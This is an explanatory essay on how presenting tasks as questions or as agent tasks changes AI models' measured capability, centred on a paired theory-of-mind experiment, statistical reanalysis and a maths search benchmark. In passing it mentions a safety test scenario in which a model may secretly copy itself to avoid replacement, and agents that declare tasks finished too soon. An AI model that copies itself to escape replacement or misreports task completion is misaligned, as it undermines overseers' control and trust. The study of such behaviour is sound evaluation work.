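# How Agentic and Non-Agentic Framing Changes Measured AI Capability

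## What changes when a question becomes an agent task

An AI model's score on a task depends partly on how evaluators present the task. They can give a language model a problem as a question to answer from the text in its prompt, or as a goal to reach by acting on an environment over several steps. Evaluators call the second kind of task agentic and the model doing it an agent. Pass rates on the same problem often differ between the two versions. The difference is large for some models and small for others, and it occasionally favours the agentic version, so the choice of version can determine which of two models looks more capable.

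The difference between question tests and agent tests mattered less when most language models only answered questions in a chat window. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes current agents as closed loops that call tools, update state and verify outcomes over long tasks. Question tests are much cheaper to run than agent tests, so evaluators have reason to hope that a question test can substitute for an agent test.

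### One belief task in two versions

Psychologists have long used the Sally-Anne task to test whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. The child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box while Sally is away, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

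*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test by having language models bring such beliefs about. One small example in the paper's materials has three goals: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. The player can move people and objects between rooms, and the people believe only what they have seen. The player can reach the goals in three moves, by bringing Olivia and the laptop into the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception. The order matters because if the laptop leaves while Olivia is still in the break room, she sees it go and the false belief never forms.

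For the question version, Slater and colleagues generate a story in which the goals have already come true and write one question for each goal. For example, a model would read that Olivia and the laptop were in the break room, that Olivia went to the cafeteria, and that the laptop was then moved to reception. It would have to say which room Olivia believes the laptop is in, which room she is in, and which room the laptop is in. It passes if all the answers are right.

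Both versions depend on the same fact, that Olivia did not see the last move. Yet when Slater and colleagues gave both to six models, the drop in performance from having to act ranged from severe to statistically undetectable.

### Capability, pass rate and scaffold

A model is capable of something, roughly, if it would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. This is close to the definition in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), which distinguishes capability from propensity, a model's tendency to do the thing at all. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but refuse to do so. Evaluators do not observe capability directly, but infer it from a *pass rate*, the share of task items that a model completes under stated conditions.

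A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, or harness, which is a program that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs a loop. On each turn, the scaffold gives the model its goal, the available actions and a record of events so far. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, such as moving the laptop to reception. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches the step limit. Slater and colleagues used ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a standard loop of this kind that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

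The scaffold, or harness, is a large part of what an agentic test measures. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the action space, memory, tool interface and recovery logic among the things a harness shapes. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid data-curation policies with a strong one. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

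*Elicitation* is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. It can change scores a great deal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised success on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. Evaluators often read an agent's score as a lower bound on its capability, since a better scaffold might have raised the same model's score. This is sensible as long as the passes are genuine, but a model that guessed the answer or had seen it in training can score above its capability.

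### What changes at once

It would be convenient if the two versions of the laptop task differed in one respect only. They differ in at least seven.

| What changes | Question version | Agentic version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A story, then questions about it | A list of goals and permitted actions |
| Answer format | The name of a room | A well-formed command with the right person or object and the right room |
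| Available information | The whole sequence of events | The starting state and the goals; the model has to supply the events |
| Feedback | None before scoring | The result of each action before the next one |
| Total computation | Enough reasoning to answer questions about a finished story | A new allowance of reasoning at every step |
| Number of steps | One answer per question | Several moves in a workable order |
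| Rule for success | Every answer is right | Every goal holds at the same time |

Slater and colleagues describe the question version as disjunctive and the agentic version as conjunctive. The labels are slightly loose, because a model must get everything right to pass either version, but they reflect a real difference. In the agentic version, an action that achieves one goal can undo another. Answers to questions don't affect each other this way. If a model gives the wrong location for the laptop in one answer, Olivia is still in the cafeteria when it answers the next question.

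An agent task can also let a model use more computation per item, which is easy to overlook. Slater and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per step (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one), so an agent that takes ten steps can use up to 40,960 on one item. Some of the effect of "being an agent" may come from this additional reasoning.

The gap in information is much wider in realistic settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate it with a model that learns it will be replaced. In their questionnaire version, the model reads a short text stating that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. The agent in the same position receives a stream of office messages about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a rival's product, with a cheerful email about an update somewhere in the middle.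 It has to work out which of these matter. Their subject is safety, in particular whether a model's answers about hypothetical conduct predict its conduct as an agent. Their conclusion can't be extended to capability without further evidence, but their description of the differences applies there too. It groups the differences more coarsely than the table does, into inputs, outputs, continual interaction and internal processing.

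Some of these changes affect only the wording. "How many apples does Maria have?" and "Your goal is to determine how many apples Maria has" pose the same problem if both prompts include the facts about the apples. Other changes require the model to do more. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) split grade-school maths problems into a question and its premises, then hid the premises in a large database of documents. In the static setting, the model's prompt contains the question and all the necessary documents. In the agentic setting, the model has only the question and two search tools, so besides doing the same arithmetic, it must decide what information it is missing, look for it, and judge when it has found enough.

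Here, *framing* means everything that differs between the question version and the agentic version of a task. *Wording* refers to changes in the text alone, and an *agentic demand* is anything the agentic version requires on top of the question version. A drop in the pass rate after a change in wording alone suggests that the model is brittle, while a drop after the addition of a search problem may only mean that searching is hard.

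### Why acting can be harder or easier

People usually expect acting to be harder than answering, and simple multiplication supports this. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The agent would then succeed 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. On the laptop task, which takes three moves, it would succeed about 94% of the time at the same 98% rate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish twenty steps only 36% of the time, so a three-point gap per step becomes a gap of about thirty points per task.

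Agentic framing can also raise the pass rate without making the model any better at producing answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. As an agent, it can try five times and check each answer perfectly, perhaps by running a program against a set of tests. It fails only if all five attempts fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵, again about 67%, which is more than triple the original rate.

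Evaluators already use both calculations to describe repeated trials. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. The twenty-step task is calculated like pass^k and the five tries like pass@k, but the repetition happens within a single attempt, and the agent has to recognize the good answer itself.

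Both calculations assume independence, which real agents violate. The step calculation assumes that each step succeeds at the same rate whatever happened on the others, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. If the agent can catch and fix half of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99% per step and it finishes 82% of the time. If mistakes cluster in a few runs instead of being spread evenly, more runs will have none, and the 67% is too low. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report findings that language models make mistakes more often once their earlier responses contain mistakes. This changes nothing when a single error fails the run, but it makes agents that might otherwise have recovered less likely to succeed.

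The retry calculation assumes that each new attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. But a model may fail because it lacks an idea, and it will probably lack that idea on the next try too. If the 20% average comes from a model that always solves a fifth of the items and never solves the rest, five tries add nothing. If it comes from a 40% chance on half of the items and no chance on the other half, five tries raise the average to about 46%. The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong answers and the agent submits the first accepted answer, the original 67% falls to about 58%.

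Most agentic tasks include both steps that can go wrong and chances to notice mistakes and try again. Which has the larger effect depends on the task, the scaffold and the model, so there is no general reason to expect the agentic version to be harder.

### A simple model of the framing effect

A small statistical model keeps these influences apart:

logit P(pass) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item + b × agentic + g(model) × agentic

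The left-hand side is the logit of the chance of passing, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). A 50% chance has a logit of 0, and a chance of about 73% has a logit of 1. On the right, "ability" is higher for models that pass more items, and "difficulty" is higher for items that fewer models pass. The variable "agentic" is 1 for the agentic version and 0 for the question version, so the last two terms are zero for questions. The number *b* is the effect of the agentic framing that all the models share, and it is negative if the agentic versions are generally harder. The term *g*(model) is what a particular model gains or loses beyond that shared effect. Statisticians call it an interaction because the effect of the framing depends on the model.

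Suppose model A has ability 1.5 and model B has ability 1.0. On an item of difficulty 0, A passes the question version 82% of the time and B passes it 73% of the time. If *b* is −1 and *g* is 0 for both, A passes the agentic version 62% of the time and B passes it 50% of the time, so both scores fall but A stays ahead.

Now let *g* be −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The agentic pass rates become 50% for A and 62% for B, so B now ranks above A. In general, B overtakes A when its advantage in *g* is larger than A's advantage in ability. If *g* is the same for every model, the framing shifts scores but cannot reorder the models, apart from sampling noise.

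A lost about 20 percentage points and B lost 23, even though *g*, the model-specific effect, was 0 for both. An evaluator who looked only at percentages might wrongly conclude that acting hurts B's score more. The same shift in logits moves a score near 50% further than one near either end of the scale, so careful comparisons of framing effects use odds.

*g* is likely to vary between models, because two models that answer questions equally well may differ in how often they botch a command or how reliably they notice their own errors. As calculated above, small differences of this kind become large ones. On *CryptoBench* (2025), a test of expert-level work on cryptocurrencies, overall accuracy generally fell when models moved from direct answers to an agentic framework, but some models held up better than others, which changed their ranking.

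Two of the model's simplifying assumptions are doubtful. One is that *b* is the same for every item. The agentic framing should lower performance more on a twenty-step task than on a three-step task. It may also lower performance more when the agent has to produce a false belief rather than a true one, because the agent then has to keep someone from seeing something. The regression that Slater and colleagues fitted has nearly the same form as the model, with properties of the goals in place of item difficulty, and it allows the agentic effect to differ between models and between true and false beliefs.

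The equation also assumes that each model has a single ability that applies to both versions. *PACE* (2026), which tries to predict agentic scores from cheaper tests, argues for this. Agentic tasks add longer horizons, tools and recovery from errors, but they draw on many of the same skills as non-agentic ones. Fixing a bug in a software project, for example, takes planning, code generation and verification, all of which non-agentic benchmarks measure. In the banking tasks of *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), however, profiles of the models' basic capabilities explained only some of their performance as agents, and gaps particular to each model persisted across subsets of tasks. The paper calls these "capability realization gaps", meaning the distance between having a capability and using it reliably during an interaction. In the equation, such a gap would appear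 as *g*.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists were using Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence* and *performance* long before language models existed. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. When a native English speaker blurts out "I swimmed yesterday," we assume she made a slip and still knows the verb.

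Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the same caution to machines, using examples from infants and animals. Babies drop their toys, seemingly without regard for gravity, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters put on puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float, babies stare longer at the floating ones, which shows that they had knowledge the first test didn't reveal. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one among humans and taught him sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that his limitation was not just vocal.

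In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid talk of what a model "knows", which makes some people uneasy. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers readily consider the first possibility but almost never the second.

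Hu and Frank (2024) studied the effect of auxiliary task demands experimentally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that creates difficulty unrelated to the capacity the test is meant to measure. For example, turning a sum into a word problem adds a demand on reading but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. They argue that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is a purer measure of the capacity, though not necessarily a more lenient one.

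Hu and Frank gave 13 openly available models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the same material in a more demanding and a less demanding form. For grammar, the more demanding form was a prompt that asked which of two sentences was more correct. In the less demanding form, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, without asking it a question. For reasoning problems, they compared producing an answer with choosing from fixed options. Models generally did worse on the more demanding form, and the loss tended to be larger for smaller models. The interaction between model size and test method was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. When they followed a single model through its training, the less demanding tests also revealed its abilities earlier.

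This is the *g* term again, with a hint about its pattern. If added demands lower weaker models' scores more, an agentic test should usually widen the gap between weak and strong models without reordering them. For agents, the evidence is suggestive at best. Hu and Frank tested only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of them took an action. One of the five model families, Pythia, mostly did not show the pattern. Hu and Frank also describe their notion of a task demand as informal.

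It is harder to decide which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity in question, but people can still disagree about the second condition. Language models did well on letter-string analogies but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If that is right, the plain question added an auxiliary demand, and an agentic version with the tool would have been a purer test of analogy.

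The laptop task has the same ambiguity. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can keep track of who believes what, planning the moves is an auxiliary demand, and a failure to plan them obscures the result. But planning is most of what the evaluator needs to measure when the question is whether the model could deceive Olivia.

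## The same belief tasks as questions and as actions

Slater and colleagues set out to isolate the demand of planning the moves. They needed several hundred tasks like the one with Olivia's laptop, each in a question version and an agentic version, and a dependable record of what every character believes after every move. They took the record-keeping from an existing question test. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presented a program called ExploreToM that generates stories about people moving between rooms and computes who believes what at each point.

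### Tracking who believes what

In ExploreToM, a story is a sequence of actions, and each action is code that turns one state of the world into the next. The code for "Charles enters the kitchen" first checks that he isn't already there, then updates his location and the beliefs of everyone present. If Anne is in the kitchen too, she now knows that Charles is there, and he knows that she is. The beliefs of people elsewhere don't change, which is why Olivia has her false belief about the laptop.

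The same record supplies the questions and their answers. When the program asks whether Anne knows that the apple is salted, it takes the answer from Anne's entry, so no language model helps write the answer key. The rules for what people know are stricter than in ordinary life. Slater and colleagues tell their human participants that people see everything that happens in their own room, never make assumptions, and don't know what is in a container unless they saw the object go in.

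Sclar and colleagues made their test hard by searching for the stories that each model was most likely to get wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored only 9% on one group of them. Slater and colleagues did not search for hard stories, but they did leave out an optional step in which a language model rewrites the bare events as flowing prose, because it had made the stories easier. Even so, their question version is probably easier than the original test. The four stronger models they tested passed about four in five of the false-belief items in the question version.

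### Building 600 items in two versions

The agentic version, NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for "non-conversational planning"), gives the model six actions. The model can bring a person into a room or take one out, put an object into a container or take it out, move an object to another room, and change a property of an object, such as a laptop's charge. The characters go where the model sends them and do nothing on their own.

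The goals are built from 24 base goals, one for each pairing of six kinds of belief with four subjects. The kinds are a true belief, a false belief, and the four ways of nesting one belief inside another, such as a false belief about someone's true belief. The subjects are an object's room, a person's room, an object's container and an object's property. Slater and colleagues used all 24 base goals on their own, plus 64 combinations of two and 32 combinations of three, for a total of 120 goals. They filled in names and places for five contexts (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), which gave 600 items. Of these, 440 contain at least one false belief and 160 contain only true ones.

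Slater and colleagues built the question versions as in the laptop example, with more questions for larger goals. In one of their two-part goals, with names filled in, Liam correctly believes Ava is in the break room. The laptop is also in the break room, and Ava believes that Liam believes it is there, but he believes it is in the lobby. The question version turns this into five short questions, each with a room as its answer. In the agentic version, the model has to let Liam see the laptop in the lobby without Ava finding out, then get it back to the break room without Liam finding out, and finish with Ava in the break room.

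Four of the six models came from Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model attempted every item in both versions.

Slater and colleagues also tested 40 paid participants recruited through Prolific, all of whom had passed two simple practice tasks. Each person did 15 items, so the group covered all 600 once. They worked by dragging people and objects around a picture of the rooms. In an earlier pilot, people using text commands like the models' did unexpectedly badly, which suggests that the interface matters for humans too. GPT-5 outscored the group on the false-belief items, 79.5% to 54.8%. The participants never took the question version, so we don't know whether having to act lowered their scores, or by how much.

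### The ranking turns over

For the 440 false-belief items, Slater and colleagues report how many each model passed in both versions, in only one, or in neither. The pass rates below are calculated from those counts. For example, Sonnet 4.5 passed 183 items in both versions and another 172 only as questions, so it passed 355 of the 440 question items, or 80.7%.

| Model | Passed both | Question only | Agentic only | Failed both | Question pass rate | Agentic pass rate |
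|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 44 | 1 | 395 | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 32 | 0 | 408 | 7.3% | 0.0% |

When the four stronger models act as agents instead of answering questions, their ranking reverses completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first to last, and GPT-5 rises from last to first.

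Some of this is probably luck. The top three question scores lie within 3.4 points of each other, and Opus 4.1 leads Sonnet 4.5 by a single item. On the agentic items, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than three points apart, a difference Slater and colleagues found was not significant. A rerun could easily swap either pair, but it would be very unlikely to undo GPT-5's move past Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was seven points behind on questions, a gap that sampling error alone would rarely produce, and 46 points ahead as an agent. Someone choosing between these two models on the question scores would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fails two out of three agentic items.

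Both Haiku models scored only seven to ten points lower when acting than when answering questions, but their scores were at the floor and could not fall further. Their small drops therefore don't show how well they cope with agentic framing.

The Haiku models can operate the environment. The variances and differences that Slater and colleagues report for the 160 true-belief items imply agentic pass rates of about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku and 86% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 88% for GPT-5 and only 64% for Sonnet 4.5. So the oldest model in the study could issue commands and finish tasks as well as the best one when it didn't have to hide anything from anyone, and difficulty with the commands can't be the main reason the Haiku models fail on false beliefs. Perhaps a model can reach many true-belief goals by putting everyone and everything in the places listed, without considering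 who is watching, and the stronger models sometimes made the job more complicated than it was, but this is a guess.

### Reading the regression

Slater and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to both versions together and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of passing in one condition divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference.

The regression uses Sonnet 4.5 as its reference model, and its effects multiply. For Sonnet 4.5, going from questions to actions multiplies the odds of passing true-belief items by 0.652. On false-belief items, the odds are multiplied by a further 0.205, so the model's estimated odds of passing when it acts are about 0.13 times (0.652 × 0.205), or roughly an eighth of, its odds when it answers questions.

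Every other model has its own additional factor, the interaction that *g* stood for in the logit model. It is 0.511 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so acting hurts Gemini more than it hurts Sonnet. For GPT-5 it is 6.123, which cancels most of the loss from acting. Both interactions are statistically significant. Opus 4.1's factor of 0.842 is not significantly different from 1.

The raw counts for Sonnet 4.5 give an odds ratio of about 0.22, which indicates a smaller gap than 0.13 does. As an agent, it passed 209 false-belief items and failed 231, for odds of 0.90. When answering questions, it passed 355 and failed 85, for odds of 4.18.

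Much of the difference between 0.13 and 0.22 comes from how odds ratios behave. The regression compares items with the same number of goals and the same context, and the same effect usually looks larger in odds among items of similar difficulty than across a mix of easy and hard ones. Comparing each item only with its own counterpart supports this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 passed 26 items only as an agent and 172 only as questions, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to the regression's 0.13.

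The other, more serious problem is that the regression has no three-way term to let the extra difficulty of acting on *false* beliefs differ between models, so all six share the factor of 0.205. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 32 false-belief items as questions and none as an agent, yet its fitted odds ratio on those items is 0.652 × 0.205 × 12.651, or about 1.7, which would mean that it does better when it has to act. The large factor of 12.651 probably reflects its success on true-belief items. GPT-5's fitted odds ratio is 0.82, a small loss from acting, while its raw one is 1.17, a small gain. The counts are a better guide than the regression to how acting affects one model's false-belief score.

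In the regression, moving the same goals from the wedding reception to the hotel multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.8, even though only the names of people, places and objects change. That is a sizeable effect for a change in wording, but switching from questions to actions had a much larger effect on each of the three models that did worse when acting.

### Comparing item by item

Since every agentic item has a question counterpart, the natural test is a paired one. McNemar's test, the standard choice for paired passes and failures, ignores the items that a model passed in both versions or failed in both, because they don't indicate which version is harder. It looks only at the discordant items, those that the model passed in one version and failed in the other. If the framing made no difference overall, these should split about evenly. With *b* items passed only as questions and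 *c* passed only as an agent, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For GPT-5, *b* is 62 and *c* is 74, so the statistic is 12² / 136, or 1.06. For Sonnet 4.5, *b* is 172 and *c* is 26, so the statistic is 146² / 198, or 107.7. If the framing had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and 10.8 about one time in a thousand. Sonnet 4.5's loss is therefore real, and GPT-5's small gain could easily be chance.

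Slater and colleagues compared GPT-5's pass rates on the question items and the agentic items with a two-proportion test, which treats the two sets as unrelated samples. They found no significant difference, and McNemar's test, which pairs the two versions of each item, gives a similar result (p = 0.33 and about 0.30, respectively). The tests agree here because GPT-5's result on one version of an item only weakly predicts its result on the other. When paired items tend to pass and fail together, a paired test can detect much smaller effects than an unpaired one.

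The two versions may still differ in difficulty for GPT-5, even though its difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for its change runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about 8, while Sonnet 4.5's runs from a loss of 39 points to a loss of 28. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the 440 items are 88 goals in five contexts each, and items that share a goal are not independent tests. In the worst case, where a model always has the same result in all five contexts, Sonnet 4.5's statistic would fall to about 21.5, which is still highly significant, and GPT-5's interval would widen to run from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14.

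Slater and colleagues also test whether failing an item as a question predicts failing it as an agent, using a measure called *normalised failure lift*. They subtract the model's overall agentic failure rate from its agentic failure rate on items it failed as questions, then divide by the largest possible value of that difference. A value of 0 means that failing the question version is uninformative, and 1 means that the model failed as an agent on every item it failed as a question.

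Sonnet 4.5 failed 85 items as questions and failed 59 of those (69.4%) as an agent. That is 16.9 points above its overall agentic failure rate of 52.5%, out of a possible 47.5 points, so the lift is 0.356. GPT-5 failed 102 items as questions but only 28 of those (27.5%) as an agent. That is 7.0 points above its overall agentic failure rate of 20.5%, out of a possible 79.5 points, so the lift is 0.088.

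From this, Slater and colleagues conclude that the predictive link holds moderately well for the middle group of models but is broken for GPT-5. The counts don't support such a sharp division. Opus 4.1 is in the middle group, but its lift is only 0.149. Odds ratios, which depend less on how often a model fails overall, rank the models differently. Failing the question version multiplies the odds of failing the agentic version by about 2.4 for Sonnet 4.5, 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.7 for GPT-5 and 1.3 for Opus 4.1, so the link is weakest for Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 is close to Gemini. GPT-5 differs from the others mainly in how often it succeeds as an agent, even on items it failed as questions. It passed 73% of those, compared with 31% for Sonnet 4.5.

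GPT-5's result changed between versions on 136 items, close to the 150 or so that would have changed if the two versions had been completely unrelated. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the results don't establish that there are 74 items GPT-5 can solve only by acting. Slater and colleagues report one result per item in each version, and they could not set GPT-5's temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero as they did for the other models. Running the question version twice would have shown how many items change when the framing stays the same.

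### Why GPT-5 might be the exception

Slater and colleagues write that it isn't clear why GPT-5 differs, but they tentatively suggest that models may become better at tasks in an agentic format as developers increasingly train them to act as agents. On this view, GPT-5 tracks beliefs no better than its rivals, but a list of goals and actions is closer to what it was trained on than a story with questions.

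This hypothesis fits GPT-5's scores but is harder to reconcile with the other models' scores. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5, yet it scored 33 points lower when acting than when answering questions. The hypothesis could still hold if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 more heavily as an agent, or on more relevant tasks, but the experiment did not measure agent training.

Agent training also doesn't necessarily carry over from one environment to another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning on search tasks refined its queries when its first attempts failed. One trained instead on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, repeated nearly the same search until it failed. If a habit as general as rewording a query doesn't transfer, training an agent to fix software may not help it much with a task like keeping secrets from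 wedding guests.

A newer model from the same company can also be a worse agent on some tasks. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, includes 609 tasks that GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.4 attempted. GPT-5 completed 78 and GPT-5.4 only 40. GPT-5.4 usually failed by stopping early. In 32% of its failures it declared the task finished too soon, and in another 49% it gave up. GPT-5 tended to continue until it ran out of steps. Such persistence could also help on the belief tasks. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for the loop that Slater and colleagues used, an agent gets one attempt by default. A model that submits with one goal still unmet fails the item, however accurately it tracks who believes what.

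The amount of reasoning is another possible explanation, since the limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens applied to each step and not to the whole item. That alone can't explain GPT-5's result, because every reasoning model gained in the same way from taking more steps. But the limit may not have applied equally to all models. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, another page of the same documentation, evaluators can set a token budget for the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's models take an effort level instead, and GPT-5's default is medium. For the Claude and Gemini models, the software translates "low" effort into 4,096 tokens and "medium" into 10,000. So GPT-5 may have been reasoning at medium effort while the Claude and Gemini models were limited to low effort.

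If so, the handicap would mostly affect the agentic version. A model may need far fewer than 4,096 tokens to follow a short story, but it could need more to work out a sequence of moves that leaves five statements true at once, especially on the first step. Unequal reasoning would then produce the pattern in the table, in which question scores are similar and agentic scores are very different. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the agent-training hypothesis, and it would be easier to check, because evaluators can count the tokens each model used.

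Slater and colleagues suggest that acting may be harder because all the goals have to hold at once. If so, the disadvantage should grow with the number of goals. They later gave GPT-5 240 additional false-belief items with four or five base goals. They report these results only in combination with the original 440 items, but subtracting the original counts gives a pass rate of 69.2% on the question version and 58.3% on the agentic version. McNemar's statistic for the added items is 5.7, a value that chance would produce about one time in sixty. GPT-5 does seem to do worse when it has to act, but only on larger problems than the main experiment contained. The regression could not have revealed this because it has no interaction between framing and the number of goals.

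A familiar format might still be why GPT-5 reaches that point later than the others. But GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the study, so its training, reasoning settings and habits as an agent all differed from the other models' at once. Reluctance to deceive could also matter, because it would lower a model's score most on the false-belief agentic items, where the three losing models fell furthest. The human group also scored much lower on false beliefs than on true ones, 55% against 89%, so reluctance is not needed to explain why those items are hard, though it could still contribute to the differences between models.

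### Newer models

All six models are now at least a year old, and no one appears to have repeated the paired experiment on their successors. The closest is *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents in a simulated physical environment can use what they know about each other's beliefs to coordinate, and also asks them about those beliefs directly. On its hard tasks, seven models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly, but none completed any task in all three of its runs. The gap is still wide in single-run averages, which make for a fairer comparison. A Gemini Pro model scored 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks, while OpenAI's o3 scored 52.5% and 5.0%. So OpenAI models can also score lower when they have to act. But with agentic scores this close to zero, it's impossible to tell whether some models lose much less than others, as GPT-5 did.

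For current models, only question scores are available. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four of them on 1,800 questions about beliefs, mostly without extended thinking. With a standard prompt to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.6%. With another method, HopTrace, all four scored between 70% and 73%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from last place to second. So the choice of method can change the ranking considerably, even when the models only answer questions.

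## Experiments that withhold information or authority

In the belief tasks, the agent knew from the start where everyone and everything was, so it only had to plan its moves. Agents at work rarely start with all the facts they need. A customer-service agent has to look up the order, and a doctor has to ask when the pain began. Several experiments give a model the relevant facts in one version of a task and make it find them, or get them from someone else, in the other.

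### Searching for the premises of a maths problem

GSM-Agent, the maths test that hides each problem's premises in a database, includes a question about how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. The answer depends on six documents, including price labels and discount records for the apples Kelly and Becky bought, but the question doesn't mention apples. OpenAI's o3 searched for electricity bills, lunch payments and membership dues before finding an order slip for Kelly's apples. It found the last of the six documents on its 35th search.

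Zhu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each premise of the problems in GSM8K, a public collection, into a realistic document such as a receipt or a chat log. They added dates so that an agent could distinguish people who had the same name in different problems. They also removed the names from the text of 30% of the documents so that searching for a name would not be enough. The full database holds 32,315 documents for 7,323 problems.

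The experiment tested 12 models on a sample of 100 problems. On the agentic version, GPT-5 solved 67%, about 33 points less than when its prompt contained the necessary documents. DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%, a drop of about 80 points. These drops imply that both models scored close to 100% on the question version, although they are nearly 50 points apart on the agentic one. Some of DeepSeek-V3's drop may come from formatting, because it gave its answer in the required form on only 82% of the problems, while GPT-5 always did.

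The models often failed to find all the relevant documents. GPT-5 found them all for 52% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3, which averaged less than one search per problem, did so for 8%. Since GPT-5 solved 67% of the problems, it must have solved at least 15% without all the relevant documents. Perhaps some documents were not essential, GPT-5 guessed well, or the original problems were in its training data. The pass rate therefore overstates how well GPT-5 searched.

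Turning a problem into documents can break it, so Zhu and colleagues kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still solve when given the question and the right documents. This check is sensible, but it pushes question scores towards 100%, so a model's loss is roughly 100 minus its agentic score. It also doesn't show that an agent could find the documents. For 88% of the sampled problems, at least one model found the answer by searching, but no model solved the other 12%. Those unsolved problems account for 12 of GPT-5's 33 lost points, which are a fair part of its loss only if the problems can be solved by searching.

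The best evidence that searching causes the loss comes from tests with smaller databases. With a sixteenth of the documents, o3's pass rate rose from 68% to 80%, Grok-4's from 53% to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 62%. The arithmetic was no easier, but there were fewer irrelevant receipts. Finding more documents didn't always help much, though. When Zhu and colleagues prompted Kimi K2 to continue whenever it tried to stop, it made 25 searches per problem instead of 5 and found all the documents 44% of the time instead of 24%, but its pass rate rose only from 37% to 40%.

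### Finding the right files in a company

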